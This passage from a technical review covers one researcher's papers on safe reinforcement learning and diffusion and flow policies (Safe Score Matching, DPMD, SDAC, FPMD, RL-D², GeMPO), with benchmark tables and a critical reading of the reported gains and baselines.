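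They used a diffusion policy instead, which produces an action by removing noise step by step from a random start and can represent a distribution with several separate peaks. In states that are feasible according to the learned safety value, training steers the policy towards higher reward among the actions that seem safe. In other states, it steers the policy towards a smaller worst violation. The method has no multiplier. In one demonstration, a simulated drone starting from almost the same place sometimes passed to the left of the obstacles and sometimes to the right.

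An earlier method, FISOR (2024), combined RCRL's formulation with a diffusion policy. Yu and Shengbo Eben Li were among its authors. FISOR learns from a fixed dataset, whereas Safe Score Matching collects new experience as it trains.

The clearest numbers come from two simulated robots with speed limits. Cost is the number of steps over the limit in a 1,000-step episode, and the budget was 25. The baselines were RCRL, RESPO, CAL and ALGD. CAL and ALGD limit average cost, and ALGD also uses a diffusion policy. RESPO trained for 10 million steps and the others for 1 million.

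| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RCRL | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |

RCRL's average cost on HalfCheetah comes almost entirely from two of its five runs, in which the multiplier fell to about zero and the robot then broke the speed limit at almost every step. The other three runs must therefore have had almost no violations. Li and colleagues used their own port of RCRL and retuned it because its reference settings were meant for 3 million steps. The shorter training may have contributed to the failures, but a multiplier that can collapse like this is a serious weakness in a safety method.

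It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the diffusion policy. On a navigation task, Li and colleagues compared two methods that both limited average cost to 5. The method with a diffusion policy had a reward of 36.25 and a cost of 1.58, while the method with a single-peaked policy had a reward of 30.89 and a cost of 8.25. Safe Score Matching had a reward of 36.10 and a cost of 1.00 on the same task, so the reachability constraint seems to have added little there. On HalfCheetah, though, ALGD exceeded the cost limit despite its diffusion policy.

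Safe Score Matching also did well on simulated aircraft. It learned to stabilise a drone in three dimensions in 1 million steps, compared with 4 million for RCRL, but with default settings it broke the constraint in 2.2% of 500 test episodes. Comparing 32 candidate actions instead of 8 when estimating safety eliminated the violations but raised the final tracking error from 0.321 to 0.454. On a circle-following task with the same altitude limits as Yu and Ma's, Safe Score Matching tracked the circle best, but RESPO identified more states as safe and was right about them more often.

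Li and colleagues acknowledge that a learned safety value does not guarantee safety. They proved that if its error is never more than ε, requiring a value of −ε or less keeps unsafe states from being classified as safe. But they could not establish ε for a network that learns from constantly changing data, and their experiments used no such margin. The analysis also assumes deterministic dynamics, as RCRL's did, and they left tests on real robots to future work.

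## Doctoral work at Harvard, from 2022

Ma began a doctorate in electrical engineering at Harvard in August 2022, with Na Li as adviser. Ma's homepage that year listed safe control and safety certificates among other research interests. The main papers since then are about training diffusion policies, which Safe Score Matching combined with RCRL's constraint. Bo Dai of Georgia Tech co-authored all four papers discussed below.

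Ma's last confirmed affiliations are Google Research and Harvard, as listed in the 21 May 2026 revision of *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2025).

Ma also worked with Li and Dai on learned representations of dynamics. A network learns features of a state and action that make the probability of each possible next state easy to compute. A 2025 paper applied this to offline imitation, where an agent learns to copy an expert from a fixed set of recordings. The features describe only how the world responds to actions, so the network can learn them from anyone's recordings, skilled or not. The agent then needs expert recordings only to learn which actions to take, which is a smaller task.

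### Why diffusion policies are hard to train

Most reinforcement learning for continuous actions uses a Gaussian policy, which draws actions from a bell curve. It therefore has a single peak, which Li, Kim and Herbert objected to in RCRL. If a car avoids an obstacle by steering −1 or +1 but hits it by steering 0, a Gaussian that covers both good actions equally has its peak at 0.

A diffusion policy can represent both options. To train one, a program adds a random amount of noise to a good action, and the network predicts which way to move the noisy action to recover the clean one. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

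This works well for imitation, where demonstrations supply the good actions. In online reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from its own attempts, the examples would have to come from the optimal policy that training is meant to find. The agent has only a Q-function, which can score any given action but doesn't generate actions.

### Weighting actions by their value

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) found two ways around this in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policy*, a paper for ICML. The first, diffusion policy mirror descent (DPMD), improves the policy in limited steps. Each new policy π should maximise:

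E[Q(s, a)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_old)

The KL term measures how far π has moved from the previous policy, π_old, and λ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old policy gave two actions, with Q-values of 3 and 1, a probability of 50% each. With λ = 1, their factors are in the ratio e² ≈ 7.4, so the better action's probability rises to 88%. With λ = 2, the ratio is e ≈ 2.7 and the probability rises to 73%.

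The formula gives the probabilities of the new policy but no samples from it. But the new policy is just the old one multiplied by a known factor, so the average of any quantity under the new policy equals a weighted average under the old one. If ℓ(a) is the denoising loss for a clean action a, then:

average of ℓ(a) under π_new = average of exp(Q(s, a)/λ) ℓ(a) under π_old, divided by Z(s)

The algorithm can therefore sample actions from its current policy, add noise as usual, and weight each action's error by exp(Q/λ). It can also leave out Z(s), which is the same for every action in a state and so doesn't change the best answer for that state.

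This objective does not account for danger. It has no cost signal or state constraint, and the KL term only keeps the new policy near the old one, which may itself be unsafe. The same is true of the three follow-up papers. A designer could subtract a penalty for danger from the reward, but that would bring back the fixed penalties that Ma's earlier work was meant to replace.

DPMD needed some adjustments to work in practice. The exponential of a large Q-value can make the loss explode, so the algorithm first rescales the Q-values by their running mean and standard deviation. Diffusion policies were also too random to act on directly. The agent therefore draws a batch of candidate actions, picks the one with the highest Q-value and adds a little Gaussian noise for exploration. Some of the benefit may come from choosing among candidates, which makes the results harder to interpret.

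The second algorithm, soft diffusion actor-critic (SDAC), trains the policy to be proportional to exp(Q/λ), without keeping it close to the old policy. It starts from a noisy action, draws several clean actions that could have produced it, and weights each by exp(Q/λ). It can draw them this way because the noise is Gaussian, so the probability of a noisy action given a clean one has the same formula, up to a constant, as the probability of the clean one given the noisy one. SDAC saves time because it doesn't have to run the current policy to get training examples for the new one.

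Ma and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem with two clusters of points, one holding 80% of the probability and the other 20%. Training used only the relative density at each location. The resulting diffusion model approximately recovered both clusters and their shares. Langevin dynamics, an older sampling method, got the shares wrong after 20 steps even though it used the exact gradient of the density.

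### Two versions of the results

The main tests used ten control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with five random seeds each. Most runs had 1 million interactions with the environment, but Humanoid, the hardest task, had 5 million. The baselines included soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, two standard algorithms without diffusion, and five other diffusion methods. Shengbo Eben Li, the co-adviser of Ma's master's degree, co-wrote the paper on one of these, DACER. DACER sends gradients back through the entire denoising process, which takes a lot of computation. *Drift, Then Spread* (2026), a later paper on policies that generate an action in one step, cites both DACER and Ma's method.

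The first version of Ma's paper, from February 2025, had only one algorithm, SDAC. It reported gains over SAC of 127.3% on Ant, a four-legged robot, and 143.5% on Humanoid. Training took 16.1 minutes, compared with 27.6 for DACER.

In the ICML version of *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policy*, no single algorithm has both the gains and the speed reported in the first version. The paper now attributes those gains to DPMD, which takes 21.1 minutes. The algorithm now named SDAC still takes 16.1 minutes, but it scores 44% below SAC on Ant.

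| Task | DPMD | SDAC | DACER | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,924 | 12,210 | 11,203 | 8,149 | 8,981 |
| Humanoid | 6,959 | 6,437 | 2,755 | 5,816 | 2,858 |
| Ant | 5,683 | 1,391 | 4,301 | 3,733 | 2,500 |
| Walker2d | 4,365 | 3,995 | 3,194 | 2,476 | 3,233 |
| Swimmer | 79.3 | 119.1 | 103.0 | 71.9 | 63.5 |
| Reacher | −3.14 | −3.37 | −3.31 | −3.10 | −65.35 |
| Pusher | −30.43 | −32.53 | −30.82 | −25.07 | −31.22 |

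DPMD is more dependable than SDAC. It's unclear why SDAC fails on Ant, since it does well on Humanoid, which has more joints to control.

The text overstates the results in both versions. The first version claims the best score on every task except Swimmer, and the ICML version claims to beat all baselines on all tasks. In both tables, TD3 is ahead on Reacher and Pusher, clearly on Pusher but within the noise on Reacher. The ICML text also gives a gain of 41.7% over SAC on Walker2d, but its table implies 35%. The abstract claims only that the algorithms outperform recent diffusion methods on most tasks, which the table supports.

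The SAC baseline is a bigger concern. Its score on Humanoid was 2,858 with a standard deviation of 2,637, which suggests that some runs largely failed, and its score on Reacher was far worse than any other method's. DPMD's gain over TD3, a tougher comparison, is 52% on Ant and 20% on Humanoid.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested SAC again in a follow-up paper, *GeMPO*, where it scored much higher, with 4,945 on Ant and 5,131 on Humanoid. A policy trained with DPMD's exponential weights got 4,719 and 5,293, so the two were about level. The two papers' tests aren't directly comparable, because the later one used a newer version of the tasks, trained for only 1 million steps on Humanoid, and averaged the last ten checkpoints instead of reporting the best average. But SAC's score on Ant almost doubled while the diffusion policy's fell, so a weak baseline probably explains much of the original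 gain.

In the later test, the diffusion policy still outperformed SAC by an average of 16.7% over six tasks. Nearly all of that advantage came from Hopper and Swimmer, and the average advantage on the other four tasks was about 1%. The case for diffusion policies on these benchmarks is therefore much weaker than the headline figures suggest. This may be due more to the benchmarks than to the policies, since a walking robot may not often face two equally good actions with a bad one in between.

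The savings in computation are more convincing. DPMD took 24% less time than DACER and used slightly less memory. It used less than a quarter of the memory of QVPO, another diffusion method that weights its loss by Q-values. QVPO also failed on Reacher and Pusher because it cannot handle negative Q-values. DPMD avoids this problem because its exponential weights are positive even when Q is negative.

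*FlowRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Dai's group that Ma did not co-write, surveys the field. It classes DPMD and SDAC as "weighted matching" methods, along with two of the follow-ups below. Methods in other families follow the gradient of the Q-function, train through the denoising steps as DACER does, or generate many actions and keep the best.

### Acting in one step

A DPMD policy is slow to use because it takes 20 denoising steps for each of 32 candidates, or 640 network evaluations per action. *One-Step Flow Policy Mirror Descent* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), led by Tianyi Chen at Georgia Tech, reduced this to one evaluation.

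Their method, FPMD, uses a flow model, which is closely related to a diffusion model. In training, a straight line connects each random starting point to an action, and the network learns the velocity along these lines. The loss has the same exp(Q/λ) weights as in DPMD. To act, the agent starts at a random point and follows the learned velocity, normally in many small steps because the direction changes along the path.

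If the policy always chooses the same action in a given state, every line leads to that action and one long step reaches it exactly. Chen and colleagues proved that, in general, the squared error of a single step is at most the variance of the policy's actions. They argued that one step is enough after training, because policies tend to become nearly deterministic as they improve. During training, when the policy is still exploring and its actions vary more, their main version, FPMD-R, uses 20 steps.

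In the steering example, a single step fails if −1 and +1 are equally likely. The ideal velocity at the start points to their average, so the step gives 0 from every starting point and the car hits the obstacle. In general, one ideal step returns the mean of the target distribution. FPMD can therefore explore with a policy that has several peaks, but the policy has to settle on one before FPMD acts in a single step. This is consistent with the proof, since the variance in the example is 1, but the argument for one-step action depends on the policy settling on one peak in every state that matters. When two actions in a state are equally good, the objective does not push the policy toward either one.

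On an RTX 6000 graphics card, FPMD-R took 0.13 milliseconds per action, the same as SAC and about an eleventh of SDAC's 1.46. The speed-up is much smaller than the reduction in network evaluations, presumably because the card can process all the candidates at once. FPMD-R scored 22% lower than DPMD on HalfCheetah and 12% lower on Humanoid, but its −23.66 on Pusher was the best result of any method. A second version, FPMD-M, learns the average velocity over the whole path, so it needs only one step during training too. It scored worse than FPMD-R, with 3,930 on Humanoid compared with 6,124.

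### Actions with many parts

The discrete diffusion paper, which Ma and Ofir Nabati led jointly, deals with actions made up of smaller choices. If an agent plans four moves ahead and has ten options for each, it has 10,000 possible plans. With 16 moves it has 10¹⁶, far too many for a network that gives each plan its own output. A common alternative is to choose the moves one after another, but that is slow and imposes an order even when the choices have no natural one, as with the players in a football team.

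Ma and colleagues used masked diffusion instead, which adds noise by replacing parts of the action with blanks until nothing is left. The network learns to fill in the blanks, several at a time if necessary, based on the parts already visible. Their method, RL-D², has two versions, and its target is again the old policy multiplied by an exponential factor. The forward version weights sampled actions much as DPMD does. The reverse version raises or lowers the probability of each denoising step according to how good the final action was, and limits the size of each change.

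Using plans of several moves, RL-D² had the highest average score relative to human players on Atari games and beat strong baselines in 36 of 56 games. Its results on MinAtar, a set of five simplified games, were more uneven. It scored about 20,600 on Breakout, where the best baseline scored 316, but only 52 on Asterix, where an ordinary DQN agent that chose one move at a time scored 284. With a fixed amount of computation, performance peaked at four moves, and longer plans improved results only with larger networks and more data.

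The difference between the two versions is clearest in the football results, where the policy controlled a whole team in a simulated 11-a-side match. The baselines were MAPPO and the Multi-Agent Transformer, which chooses the players' actions one after another. The table gives win rates.

| Training steps | RL-D², reverse | RL-D², forward | Multi-Agent Transformer | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 99.4% | 98.1% | 91.3% | 53.9% |
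| 100 million | 0.0% | 68.5% | 10.2% | 4.8% |

The forward version learns quickly because its weights push the policy hard towards the best actions it has found. This weighting also makes it fragile, and it can collapse if λ is badly tuned. Ma and colleagues recommend the forward version where data or computation is scarce, and the reverse version where simulation takes little computation.

They also used the forward version to adjust a model that generates DNA sequences, with predicted gene activity as the reward. Compared with DRAKES, a method that sends gradients back through the whole generation process, it cut memory use from 66.4 to 10.6 GB and training time from 268 to 97 minutes, and achieved a higher reward.

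### Learning from bad actions

GeMPO, which Ma led jointly with Chenxiao Gao and first released in March 2026 as SiMPO, addresses a weakness of the exponential weights. They give most of the weight to a few of the best actions and almost none to bad actions, so the network learns hardly anything from the bad ones. A policy that starts near a mediocre solution can get stuck there.

Ma and colleagues showed that the exponential comes from using KL as the distance between policies. Other distances lead to other increasing functions, such as a straight line or a square, and some of these can be negative. The linear weight is (Q − ν)/λ, where ν is a baseline that keeps the average weight at 1. For two equally likely actions with Q-values of 3 and 1, setting λ to 0.5 makes ν 1.5 and gives weights of 3 and −1. The negative weight reverses the network's update for the second action, so the denoising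 process steers away from it.

They proved that the resulting target has an expected Q-value at least as high as the old policy's. But a target with negative weights can assign negative probability to some actions, which no real policy can do, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained policy improves.

A simple experiment supports the idea. The reward had two peaks, and the policy started at the lower one. With linear weights and no negative values, it stayed there every time. With square or exponential weights, it sometimes failed to reach the higher peak. When negative weights down to −0.3 were allowed, the policy escaped the lower peak.

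On the MuJoCo tasks, the choice of weights made little difference. With scores averaged over six tasks and scaled so that SAC gets 100, square weights scored 117.0, exponential weights 116.7 and linear weights 113.2. Adding small negative weights to the linear version slightly improved results on two tasks.

The benefit was larger for DNA. The best baseline, RL-D², had a predicted activity of 6.52. Square weights raised this to 6.77, and negative weights down to −0.3 raised it to 7.45, 14.3% above the baseline. But when Ma and colleagues allowed weights down to −0.5, the score dropped to 5.62 and varied much more between runs. They acknowledge that negative weights can leave the loss without a lower bound, since the network can keep reducing it by making its error on a bad action larger. For now, the designer has to find a safe limit on negative weights by trial and error.
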